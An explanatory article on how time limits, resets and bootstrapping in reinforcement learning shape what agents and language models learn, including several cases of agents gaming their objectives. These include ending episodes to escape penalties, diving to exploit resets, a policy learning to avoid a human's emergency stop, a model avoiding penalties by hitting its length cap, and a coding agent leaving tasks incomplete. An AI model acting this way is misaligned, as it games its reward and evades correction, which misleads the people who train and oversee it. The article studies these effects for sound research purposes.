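With Pardo and colleagues' γ of 0.99, this gives a value of about 31 for a cell two moves from the larger goal, 20 at three moves and 12 at four. But an agent that starts four moves away can't reach the goal in three steps, so it loses 3 units of reward by trying. The objective is correct here, but the algorithm learns the wrong values from it.

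Their third example, Queue of Cars, shows a time-aware agent taking more risk as time runs out. The agent's car is nine slots from an exit, behind a queue of cars. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving it forward. Overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it forward but a 10% chance of causing a collision, which ends the episode. The only reward is 1 unit for reaching the exit.

When the agent is one slot from the exit with two steps left, it has a 90% chance of getting out if it stays in the queue first and overtakes only if necessary, compared with 88% if it overtakes at once. With one step left, its chance is 80% if it overtakes and 50% if it stays in the queue. The agent should therefore wait at first and overtake at the end, because a collision on the last step scores 0, the same as running out of time. In the experiments, a time-aware agent trained with PPO adapted the risks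 it took to the time left and the distance to the exit. Time-unaware agents couldn't adapt to the time left, and they learned suboptimal strategies that varied with the random seed.

### The lunge at the finish line

Pardo and colleagues then compared PPO with and without the remaining time as an input on 19 simulated movement tasks, all but one with a limit of 1,000 steps. Adding the input improved performance and stability on many of them. At γ = 0.99, the agents without it often kept pace at first and then stopped improving. As they got better at staying upright, they reached the time limit more often, and similar-looking states began to produce conflicting returns. At γ = 1, where these returns are undiscounted sums, the agents without the input often failed badly.

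On a pole-balancing task, the time-aware agent learned that its expected return shrinks as the end approaches, while the time-unaware agent learned a constant.

The clearest example of damage after the time limit is Hopper, a one-legged robot, in runs limited to 300 steps. Near the end of the episode, the time-aware agent threw itself forward to gain a little more distance, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The lunge would generally have led to a fall if the simulation had continued, but the fall would have come after the last reward. The time-unaware agent did not learn to lunge.

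A lunge makes sense in a race that really ends after 300 steps. For a robot that is meant to keep hopping, Pardo and colleagues add an estimate of the rewards beyond the limit, a method they call partial-episode bootstrapping.

Engineers ran into the same problem with a robot meant for use outside the simulator. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) trained a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to reach a target within a set time. The controller receives the remaining time as an input. Training episodes lasted six seconds, and the main reward, for being close to the target, arrived only near the end. When that reward period was too short, the controller learned to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment. The simulation then reset before the robot could crash, as a real one would have.

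Rudin and colleagues rewarded the robot over the whole final second of the episode, which was long enough that it had to come to a stable stop. Lunging at the target in the last instant would therefore improve only a small part of the reward. They also had to add a penalty for standing still far from the target, because discounting let the robot increase its return by postponing the penalties that came with walking.

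After training, the robot would walk continuously if the target was kept three metres ahead of it and the remaining-time input was held constant. A large value produced a slow, safe gait, and smaller values made the robot hurry. The controller responds to this input whether or not an episode is about to end.

### Ending the episode to escape a penalty

Some agents can end an episode before the designer's time limit, by leaving the permitted area, falling over or declaring the job finished. Since a terminal state has a value of 0, an agent gains by ending the episode whenever it expects the rest of the return to be negative. For example, if it expects to lose 1 unit of reward at each of the next 200 steps, stopping now avoids a total undiscounted loss of 200.

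*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, isolates this effect. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. It should keep moving if every reward is +1 and end the episode immediately if every reward is −1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a general version for an idealised agent that knows the true probabilities of its environment. If all rewards are negative and some action leads to certain immediate death, the agent takes such an action. If no reward is negative, it avoids certain death.

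Subtracting the same constant from every reward can turn an agent that avoids ending its episode into one that tries to end it. Without discounting, the subtraction does not change the ranking of episodes of equal length.

Irpan (2018), then a researcher at Google Brain, describes a colleague who was training an agent to navigate a room. Walking out of bounds ended the episode without a penalty. Penalties inside the room were common and positive rewards were hard to reach, so the agent learned to walk out. Irpan warns that the story is second-hand and that he hadn't seen a video of the behaviour, but the objective would reward it.

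*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) uses the term "termination bias" for an agent's tendency to end the episode quickly when every reward is negative. This matters in imitation learning because the algorithm builds the rewards from demonstrations and may accidentally make them all negative. Rewards that are always positive cause the opposite problem. According to *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), they give the agent an incentive to loop near the demonstrated path and keep collecting reward.

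Designers can use this opposite effect. *DeepMimic* (2018) trained simulated characters to perform acrobatics and other movements. A fall ended the episode and the character received no reward for the remaining time, which acted as a punishment for falling.

The punishment can also be too strong. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) fine-tuned a robot policy while a human expert could press an emergency stop. When the training code treated each stop as a termination, the policy learned to avoid interventions above all else, and its success rate collapsed. This happened even though the extra reward for fine-tuning was always zero, because a stop still cut off the rewards the policy would otherwise have collected. The researchers therefore treated the stop as truncation, which keeps the value of the next state in the update.

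An agent that can end its own episode can move the reward cutoff to before slow damage appears. Suppose the maintenance agent has no time limit and γ = 1, but can declare the job finished at any step. If each leak starts 300 steps after the shortcut that causes it, the agent can take a shortcut at each of the first 300 steps and then declare the job finished before the first pipe leaks. It keeps 300 units of reward, and none of the leaks count. Removing the time limit wouldn't make training count this damage unless somebody also checked the building after the agent left.

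An agent that hasn't planned this from the start may still gain by leaving early. If it has 25 units of ordinary reward left to earn and two leaks still to come, staying is worth 5 units. With three leaks, staying is worth −5, so it does better to leave at once.

### Language models near a stated end

Language-model agents also work under limits on tokens, turns or money. Repeated games are a simple way to test how models respond to a known end. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting scores higher in any single round, but the other player can retaliate in the next. Retaliation is impossible after the last round, so a player who cares only about its own score should defect then. If both players expect that, the threat of retaliation no longer deters defection in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

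In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on a range of games and told them how many rounds each game would last. In ten-round cooperation games, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds and 0% in the tenth. In their written reasoning, the Gemini 3 models also went from often mentioning "trust" and "reputation" to often mentioning "strategic" and "defect". Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated about 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20% for people in similar experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated.

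The Claude models' cooperation rate fell from nearly 100% in the first round, but the approaching end probably had little to do with it. Affonso ran the most advanced models against fixed strategies, some of which always defect, and Opus 4.6 usually matched its opponent's previous move, cooperating 93% of the time after the opponent cooperated and 4.5% after it defected. The advanced models played each opponent only once per game, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Gemini's drop to zero in a single round is harder to explain unless it was responding to the known end.

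Other experiments vary what the models know. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), the prompts gave the current round but not the length of the game, which was always 15 rounds. Cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the last round. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents repeatedly chose amounts, and larger amounts were more selfish. One agent chose a slightly more selfish amount in the ninth round, and in the last round it chose exactly the amount that maximised its own profit.

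Smaller models may respond more crudely to a stated end. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model cooperated less when the game had a known length than when it might continue indefinitely, but it didn't defect more in the last round. Models with fewer parameters didn't respond to the length at all.

These experiments show that some trained models change their behaviour at a stated end, but not that time limits in training caused this. The Gemini models could have learned last-round defection from texts about game theory, which describe it at length.

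In ordinary work, an agent may also misjudge how much of its budget remains. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five leading agents to predict upper and lower bounds on their remaining budget at each step, and to warn when they were unlikely to finish. Stronger agents weren't reliably better at this, since the correlation between general ability and budget awareness was only about 0.35. *BAGEN* also found that budget awareness can be trained. Many current agents may therefore fall somewhere between time-aware and time-unaware.

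An agent that underestimates its remaining budget may start cutting corners too soon. The software company Cognition observed this when it rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The budget in this case was the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can handle at once. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and that it took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it estimated that the window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left.

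Reminders in the prompt helped only if they appeared at both the beginning and the end. Enabling a window of one million tokens but letting the model use only 200,000 worked better. The model then behaved as if it had ample room, and the shortcuts stopped. Cognition reported this as an engineering observation, without a controlled comparison, so we can't tell from it whether limits in training caused the behaviour. The remedy resembles ANYmal's, where a constant remaining-time input let the robot keep walking without ever reaching its final second.

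## Can bootstrapping carry costs past the end of an episode?

A learner that bootstraps can account for costs that would occur after an episode ends. When a time limit stops the episode, the learner can add its estimate of the last state's value, which may already include costs that appeared in other episodes. This works only if the algorithm handles the last step correctly and other episodes have covered what happens after that state.

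### Two targets for the last step

Suppose the agent's last action brings a reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$. TD learning should then move the estimate for the previous state towards

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at termination} \\ r + \gamma\, v(s') & \text{at truncation} \end{cases}$$

The lower line is partial-episode bootstrapping, which Pardo and colleagues recommend for tasks that are meant to continue past the time limit. It rests on an identity. The value of a state at step $t$ is the expected sum of the rewards up to the limit and the discounted value of the state at the limit:

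$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{T-t} \gamma^{\,i-1} R_{t+i}\Big] + \gamma^{T-t}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi}(S_T)\big]$$

With this target, the time limit only determines how much of the return the learner observes and how much it has to estimate. It no longer changes the objective.

Suppose a hopping robot earns 1 unit per step. At γ = 0.99, hopping forever is worth 100. If a time limit stops the robot in mid-hop, the correct target for the last step is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If the robot falls, the correct target is 1. A learner that treats the time limit as a termination uses a target of 1 in both cases.

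If the robot can't see the time, its estimate settles somewhere between 1 and 100. *Intelligent Switching in Reset-Free RL* (Patil, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) shows that the error shrinks a state's estimated value more when episodes time out there more often. If a state's updates are spread evenly over an episode of $T$ steps, a fraction $1/T$ of them lose the term $\gamma v(s')$. On average, the learner behaves as if its discount factor were $\gamma(1 - 1/T)$. With γ = 0.999 and a limit of 1,000 steps, this halves the effective horizon from 1,000 steps to 500. A designer who raised γ to give late costs more weight could lose much of the benefit because of this error.

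The opposite mistake is to bootstrap at a real ending. The target for a fall then becomes $r + \gamma\, v(\text{fallen})$. Since the agent never acts from the fallen state, no update corrects that estimate. If a neural network gives a fallen robot nearly the same value as an upright one, falling barely lowers the agent's estimated return.

### Two hours of hopping

In Pardo and colleagues' two-goal grid world, episodes last only three steps. With partial-episode bootstrapping, the agent learned to head for the goal worth 50 from every cell, which is the best policy when time is unlimited. It values a cell four moves from that goal at about 45, compared with 12 for the agent that treats the limit as a termination. No episode that starts in that cell can reach the goal, but episodes that start closer can, and bootstrapping passes the goal's value back to cells farther away.

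Pardo and colleagues then trained two simulated robots, Hopper and the two-legged Walker, in episodes of 300 steps and tested them for up to a million steps. PPO with partial-episode bootstrapping significantly outperformed standard PPO. Even when Hopper's training episodes lasted only 200 steps, it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time.

The Hopper "photo finish" described earlier shows how bootstrapping can account for losses that would come after the time limit. A robot that lunges on the last step ends off balance. Falls also happen in the middle of training episodes, so the learner has probably seen similar postures lead to a fall and the loss of all later rewards. Bootstrapping from the final posture includes that loss, even though the episode ends before the robot hits the ground.

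In another task, a ball had to push a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, while tests lasted 1,000 steps. The bootstrapping agent again reached far more targets than the standard one.

The correct target also made experience replay, which stores past transitions and reuses them for training, more reliable. As an agent improves, it times out in different places, so a learner that treats timeouts as terminations trains on outdated endings. In a grid-world test, that learner's performance deteriorated quickly as the store grew. With partial-episode bootstrapping, the size of the store made almost no difference.

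### "Terminated" and "truncated"

For years, popular software made the mistake easy to make. Gym, a library of training environments first released by OpenAI, reported the end of an episode with a single flag called `done`. A separate entry showed whether a time limit had ended the episode, but many programmers didn't know about it. In July 2022, the library's maintainers checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial", according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*. (DQN is the bootstrapping algorithm that DDQN builds on.) Only one of the four handled time limits correctly.

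Gym version 0.26 and its successor, Gymnasium, therefore replaced `done` with two flags, `terminated` and `truncated`. This requires only a small change to the learning code, which now multiplies the next state's value by (1 − `terminated`) instead of (1 − `done`), so that value is no longer removed when an episode ends at a time limit.

The maintainers had considered a special version of `done` that carried the extra information. They rejected it because old programs would have kept running and ignored the distinction. They also considered returning a discount factor instead of a flag, as Google's TensorFlow Agents library does. That would have caused a similar compatibility problem and put part of the learning method into a library meant only to describe environments.

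Even with separate flags for termination and truncation, a designer has to decide which one applies to each ending. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, for example, counts a robot going out of bounds as truncation. Under that rule, Irpan's colleague's agent, which walked out of a room to escape penalties, would have gained little from leaving, because the update would have included the estimated value of continuing from the boundary, with the penalties still to come.

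### What has to happen before the leak can count

Even with the correct target, a leak after the time limit can lower the value of the shortcut only if the agent observes a trace of the botched pipe, other training episodes have reached the leak, and discounting has not made the leak's penalty negligible.

Suppose every episode lasts 100 steps and starts with undamaged pipes, and the agent can see how long ago it botched a pipe. For now, let γ = 1 and let all estimates start at 0.

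If the delay $D$ is 30 steps, a shortcut at step 10 causes a leak at step 40. The −10 then moves back through the estimates, as it did in the first example, until every botched pipe that has yet to leak has an estimated value of −10. A shortcut at step 90 would cause a leak at step 120, after the episode has ended. But when the episode stops at step 100, the learner has already learned the value of a pipe botched ten steps ago from early shortcuts, whose leaks happened within an episode. The last target is 0 + (−10), so the late shortcut's estimated value also becomes 1 − 10 = −9.

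If $D$ is 150, even a shortcut at step 1 doesn't leak before the episode stops. The learner still bootstraps at every time limit, but from an estimate of 0 that no experience has corrected, so the shortcut scores +1. The same happens whenever $D$ is at least as long as the episode. Partial-episode bootstrapping targets the return without a time limit, so the objective includes the leak, but the algorithm has no data from which to learn about it.

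The learner needs to see the pipe's age because bootstrapping relies on evidence in the episode's last state. With the poor sensors from the earlier example, the shortcut would keep its advantage of 1 unit. A learner that doesn't bootstrap also misses consequences after the episode ends. For example, a Monte Carlo learner gives the shortcut at step 90 a return of +1. This remedy therefore has limited application to language models, since their training seldom bootstraps.

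Discounting applies as if there were no time limit. The bootstrapped value is weighted by $\gamma^{T-t}$ and already includes the discount for the remaining steps before the leak, so a leak $D$ steps after the shortcut has a total weight of $\gamma^D$. The break-even delay at γ = 0.99 is therefore still 229 steps. If the leak takes longer than that, the shortcut would have the higher discounted return even if the learner's estimates were perfect.

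In this example, two episodes can pass through exactly the same state, one where a pipe was botched ten steps ago, but the states of real buildings never repeat so exactly. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, illustrate this by comparing an ant on a sheet of paper, whose path often crosses itself, with a fly in a room, whose path rarely does. In realistic tasks, information from one episode reaches another only if the neural network gives similar values to similar states.

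They tested this with agents that moved boxes around a grid. In one test, agents trained to move boxes between adjacent quarters of the board had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. Performance fell rapidly as the number of boxes grew, even for agents that used TD learning. In another test, agents had to move more boxes than they ever had in training, and Monte Carlo methods often did about as well as TD. Network size mattered more than the choice between the two methods. These tasks rewarded agents for reaching goals and had no delayed penalties, but they suggest that bootstrapping could easily fail to carry the cost of a leak past the end of an episode in a building with many pipes.

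### Starting with an old leak

If no episode lasts long enough to contain the leak, the designer can start some episodes later in the pipe's life. For example, with the earlier 150-step delay, 100-step limit and γ = 1, some episodes could start with a pipe that was botched 80 steps before. The pipe leaks 70 steps into the episode, and the learner learns that pipes botched 80 or more steps ago are worth −10. An ordinary episode with a shortcut at step 5 ends 95 steps after the repair, so bootstrapping from its last state now adds −10 to the shortcut's estimated return. With more training, the −10 spreads to the values of more recently botched pipes, and eventually even the estimate for a shortcut at step 90 includes it.

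The shortcut and the leak don't have to occur in the same episode. If the leak comes 1,000 steps after the shortcut, 100-step episodes starting at about ten evenly spaced ages could form a chain between them, although each extra link gives errors in the estimates another chance to spread.

Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues explain in *Exploring Restart Distributions* (2018) why training from unusual starting states can help an agent that will always start from the usual one. A policy is optimal from a state only if it is also optimal from every state it can reach from there, so practice in later states improves decisions in earlier ones. This argument holds when the learner stores a separate value for each state. But a neural network shares its parameters between states, so extra practice on old pipes can worsen its estimates for new ones.

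In their experiments, the simulator saved states that the agent had visited and restarted some episodes from them. These restarted episodes supplied 10% of the training data. In two movement tasks, they lasted only ten steps, and the learner bootstrapped at the end of each one. Performance improved in all four environments, most of all where exploration was hard.

Saved states can reveal the 150-step leak if the simulator also saves states from restarted episodes, because a pipe can then age from one episode to the next until it leaks. But one version of the method gives a restarted episode only the time that remained in the original, so an episode restarted from step 60 would stop after 40 more steps, and no pipe would get past its hundredth step.

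The designer could also let training episodes run longer. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates how much longer they must run for the missing part of the return to become negligible. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in magnitude, stopping $k$ steps after the nominal limit omits at most $r_{\max}\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$ from the return of any step before that limit. With $r_{\max} = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, 688 extra steps keep the omission below 1. This replaces an estimate with observed rewards but makes episodes much longer.

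### Why resets erase evidence

The learner never observes the leak, which takes 150 steps to appear, because each reset replaces the botched pipe with a sound one. If the building carried over between episodes, the leak would appear 50 steps or more into the next episode. A learner that kept its value estimates and could still observe the pipe's age could then trace the penalty back to the shortcut.

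Resets also stop the risk of permanent damage from accumulating across episodes. If an agent has a 0.1% chance per step of doing something it can't undo, about 10% of 100-step episodes end with such damage, and the reset repairs it. Without resets, the chance of permanent damage is 63% after 1,000 steps and nearly 100% after 10,000.

In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) measured this with a simulated robot arm that pushed objects to targets on a table. As they moved the targets closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10% to 95% for agents trained without resets, but stayed at zero for agents trained with them. When they added a shelf below the edge, within the arm's reach, objects left the table as often as before, but no run ended with one out of reach, so the failures came from the robot's inability to recover the object.

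Removing resets therefore exposes lasting damage, but it can also prevent the agent from learning to avoid it. Once the object is on the floor, the robot has nothing left to push and can't practise the safer alternative.

### Learning to undo

Engineers who train real robots often can't avoid this problem, because each reset may need a person to pick something up. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies that took turns. One attempted the task, and the other, the reset policy, tried to return everything to its starting state. If the reset policy's value function predicted that an action would make recovery too unlikely, the reset policy took over before the agent took that action.

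In a task where a robot could knock a puck out of reach, the method earned the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. For a running robot near a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many and earned a substantially higher reward. A maintenance agent trained this way would have to restore any pipes it damaged, but only if it could see the damage, because a pipe that looked sound would count as a successful reset.

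Simply leaving out the resets did not work. In a ball-in-cup task, an agent without a reset policy caught the ball once, then kept it in the cup to collect the maximum reward and got no more practice at catching. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, also found that standard algorithms generally learned much better policies when random resets occasionally interrupted training. Without resets, a humanoid robot learning to stand up spent long periods stuck near the same low position. Resets erase evidence of slow damage, but they also give the learner the varied experience it needs to make good estimates.

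When a second controller takes over after a failure, the learner still needs a target for the action that caused the failure. *ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026) studies this problem with small racing cars that automatically drove away from the wall after a crash. Counting the crash as a termination discards everything the car could earn after recovering, a loss the paper calls a "hidden collision penalty". Counting it as an ordinary timeout treats recovery as instantaneous. The paper's method bootstraps from the state after recovery and discounts that state's value by the time recovery took. The table compares the three approaches on a simulated track, using γ = 0.99 and the average recovery time of 38 steps.

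| Treatment of a crash in training | Later value lost to the recovery | Average test return | Test runs ending in a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | 100% | 52.9 | 70% |
| Timeout with instant recovery | 0% | 11.1 | 100% |
| Actual recovery time | about 32% | 139.7 | 3% |

Not all of the improvement came from the bootstrapping rule, because the best version also subtracted an estimate of the average reward to stabilise learning. Without that step, the return was only 47.4. Honda and colleagues also assume that the car can always recover, so their method doesn't cover crashes that wreck the car.

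### Letting value cross a reset

Partial-episode bootstrapping bootstraps from the last state before the reset, when the botched pipe is still there. A designer can instead treat the reset as an ordinary step and bootstrap from the state after it, which for the maintenance agent would be a new building with sound pipes. The late shortcut would then keep its gain of 1 unit, because the leak would not count against it.

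Agents trained in this way can learn to exploit resets. In *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, Farrahi and Mahmood (2025) treated each fall by the Hopper robot as leading to the fresh start that followed. Hopper could then maximise its average reward by diving forward, falling, being reset and diving again, because diving is faster than hopping. After they removed a constant reward and added a penalty of 500 units for each fall, the robot learned to hop as well as one trained in ordinary episodes.

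Wan and colleagues saw the same trade-off in a simulated humanoid. With a penalty of 10 units per reset, an agent that counted rewards after a fall had about 164 falls in 10,000 steps, compared with 1.4 for an agent whose return stopped at the fall. The first agent also earned more reward per step. In a separate comparison, raising the penalty from 1 unit to 100 reduced the falls from 215 to about 2, with almost no loss of other rewards. The effect varied between robots and algorithms, but a higher penalty usually meant fewer resets.

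Designers sometimes want an agent to value rewards that come after an episode ends. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues gave game-playing agents a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. They let the return from this bonus continue past "game over", so that an agent wouldn't avoid a risky jump towards an unexplored room just because it might die. The return from the game's own points still stopped at "game over", because otherwise an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose and repeat.

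Since a return is a sum, the learner can estimate the two parts separately and add them:

$$V = V_{\text{points}} + V_{\text{novelty}}$$

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with rare rewards and many deadly obstacles, agents explored more rooms when the novelty return crossed episode boundaries, although average scores were similar. Novelty suits this treatment because a room the agent has explored remains familiar after the game restarts. The bonus comes from the prediction error of a network that keeps training from one game to the next.

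## Where does the cutoff fall when language-model agents are trained?

Developers rarely discount rewards when they train language models. Yang and colleagues found in their June 2026 survey that nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1 and that researchers seldom try other values. Responses have a maximum length, so returns stay finite without discounting. Whether a consequence counts usually depends on when the grader assigns the score and what it checks.

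### One score at the end

A language model usually receives no reward while it writes. After its last token, a grader assigns a single score $R_T$, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The return from token $t$ is then

$$G_t = \gamma^{\,T-t-1} R_T$$

At γ = 1, the discounted return equals $R_T$ for every token, so a wrong assumption in the first line of a response counts as much as a slip in the last line, even if 20,000 tokens separate them. At γ = 0.99 per token, the final score would have practically no weight for the first line of a response that long.

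A few researchers do discount by token. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) lists some runs in which the main reward and a penalty had separate discount factors, between 0.99 and 1. Those runs allowed responses of up to 14,336 tokens. At γ = 0.999, a reward at the end of a response of that length would have less than a millionth of its full weight at the first token.

The grader often checks very little of what the model wrote. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives a response to a maths problem +1 if the final answer is correct and −1 if it is not. The researchers converted the problems so that every answer is an integer, which a simple rule can check. A response can run to 20,480 tokens, but its score depends only on that integer and a penalty for excessive length.

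A coding agent's score may depend only on whether a fixed set of tests passes. Those tests can miss damage that has already happened.

### Credit from a group of attempts

To turn a score into an update, a training method needs to know whether the score was better or worse than expected. The difference is the advantage. Most current methods estimate it without a value function. GRPO, the best known of them, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the scores:

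$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_n)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_n)}$$

If three of four attempts score 1 and the fourth scores 0, each successful attempt has an advantage of +0.58 and the failed one has −1.73. Training then raises the probability of every token in the successful attempts and lowers the probability of every token in the failed one.

This uniform credit becomes less informative as runs get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a wrong tool call at turn 3 that receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. The learner can single out the wrong call only by averaging over many runs.

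Comparing attempts also hides damage common to all of them. If the same leak lowers every attempt's score by 10 points, the average also falls by 10 and the advantages stay the same. DAPO leaves out groups where every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, because they would produce no update.

### Credit from a value function

PPO, as developers usually apply it to language models, trains a value function alongside the policy. In this role the value function is known as a critic, and it predicts the final score from the text so far. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) uses the changes in that prediction to assign credit to individual tokens. It adds up the current TD correction, $\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$, and all later ones, giving less weight to those further ahead:

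$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter λ ranges from 0 to 1. At λ = 0, a token gets credit only for the change that follows immediately. At λ = 1 and γ = 1, the critic's later estimates cancel out. The credit is then the actual return minus the critic's estimate at token $t$, which is Monte Carlo credit with a baseline.

Between those extremes, the weight of a late penalty depends on how soon the critic's estimate reflects the damage. In the plumbing example with γ = 1, the shortcut gains 1 unit and causes a leak 100 tokens later, with a penalty of 10 units. Before the shortcut, the critic's estimate of the return is 0. A good critic lowers its estimate to −10 as soon as the agent botches the pipe, so the shortcut's own correction is 1 − 10 = −9 and no later correction is needed. A poor critic's estimate doesn't change until the pipe leaks. The −10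 then appears 100 tokens after the shortcut, and at λ = 0.95 its weight is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%.

| λ | Shortcut's advantage with a good critic | Shortcut's advantage with a poor critic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | −9 |
| 0.99 | −9 | −2.7 |
| 0.95 | −9 | +0.94 |

With the poor critic and λ = 0.95, training favours the shortcut whenever the leak comes 45 or more tokens later.

So λ can act like a discount factor, but unlike γ, it doesn't change the objective. Lowering γ makes the leak count for less however good the critic is, while lowering λ makes the algorithm rely more on the critic. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) points out that a perfect value function gives unbiased updates even when λ is below 1.

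A λ of 0.95 is common in older reinforcement learning tasks, such as simulated robots and Atari games, and some developers carried it over to language models. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025), for example, reports training with γ = 1 and λ = 0.95. The objective counted late rewards in full because γ was 1, but with λ at 0.95, credit for the early part of a long response had to come almost entirely from the critic.

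If that critic's training targets also use λ = 0.95, the final score barely affects its estimates for early tokens. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) identifies this problem and recommends training the critic with λ = 1, so that it learns directly from final scores. According to *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), a survey of related methods, the resulting algorithm keeps λ = 0.95 for updating the policy.

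Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, show that developers could easily miss a bad critic. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should have brought its score close to 100%. With λ = 0.99, the critic soon appeared to predict its targets almost perfectly, but the policy's training remained unstable. The targets were easy to predict because they contained the critic's own earlier estimates. Training the critic on final scores instead made the policy's training more stable.

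A fixed λ also treats long responses differently from short ones. At λ = 0.99, a correction at the end of a 100-token response has 37% of its weight at the first token, but after 1,000 tokens it has only 0.004%. Qi and colleagues therefore adopted a method that adjusts λ to the response length $L$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

The weight at the first token is then about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, whatever the length. With their preferred α of 0.4, that is about 8%. In their test, the model learned the training problems fastest with λ fixed at 0.99, but its accuracy on separate competition problems soon declined. Setting λ to 1 avoided the decline but slowed learning. Adjusting λ for length gave the best compromise.

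Other developers use λ = 1. *Reinforced MLLM* cites Open-Reasoner-Zero, which improved its benchmark results with ordinary PPO and γ = λ = 1. Venkatraman and colleagues use λ = 1 for both the critic and the policy, and the main experiments in *TPPO* (2026) use γ = λ = 1.

Venkatraman and colleagues also improved the critic by giving it information that the policy didn't have. In one task, a model filled in a Sudoku grid one cell per turn while the critic had access to the solution. An ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle to recognise a bad entry, but this one could compare the entry with the answer. The extra information helped more on Sudoku than on any other task they tried. However, because a critic learns to predict the score, even a perfect one gives no weight to kinds of damage that the grader never penalises.

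### When a response hits the length cap

A response that reaches the length cap usually has no final answer to grade, although the model might have found the right one with more tokens. Developers handle such responses in several ways, and their choice affects what the model learns from everything it did before the cap.

The simplest treatment is to score a truncated response as a failure. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, give it 0, the same as a wrong answer. When they began training one model with a cap of about 8,000 tokens, roughly 40% of its responses hit the cap. Overall accuracy is the share of responses that finish multiplied by the accuracy of those that do, so a model can raise its score just by writing less. For example, if accuracy on finished responses stays at 70%, cutting the truncated share from 40% to 10% raises overall accuracy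 from 42% to 63%.

Over the first 100 training steps, overall accuracy rose because fewer responses reached the token cap, while accuracy among finished responses fell sharply. Finished responses began to improve only later. When He and colleagues tested the model with a cap of about 32,000 tokens, it was still about as accurate as before on competition problems, though its average response had shrunk from 12,500 tokens to 5,400. Both accuracy and length increased again when they raised the cap in later training.

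A second treatment is masking, which sets the advantage of every token in a truncated response to zero, so the response contributes nothing to the update. The DAPO paper argues that the usual penalty can punish sound reasoning merely for being long. In its experiments, masking raised a model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 30% to 36%.

He and colleagues tried masking too, but dropped it. When they also excluded truncated responses from the group average, accuracy among finished responses improved, but the share of truncated responses kept rising and overall training accuracy fell. They describe this as a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing the task better. Masking brought no gain at the 32,000-token cap either.

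The rise in truncated responses makes sense because training reduces the probability of responses that finish with a wrong answer but does not penalize truncated ones. The model can avoid a penalty by running out of tokens, much as the agent trained by Irpan's colleague avoided penalties by walking out of the room.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, compared no masking, full masking and partial masking of truncated responses on programming problems. Partial masking applied only to a random share of the truncated responses that weren't wrong and hadn't started to repeat themselves. With full masking, performance rose quickly and then dropped. With partial masking, performance was more stable and ended higher than with either alternative.

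Masking can also remove most of the training data. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes a run that stalled after he switched on a widely recommended masking option. Many of the model's responses were long for good reasons and hit the cap, so masking left few in each group to compare. Verma raised the cap to address this. He still considers masking reasonable when truncation is rare. Differences in how often responses were truncated may partly explain why masking helped in one project and failed in others.

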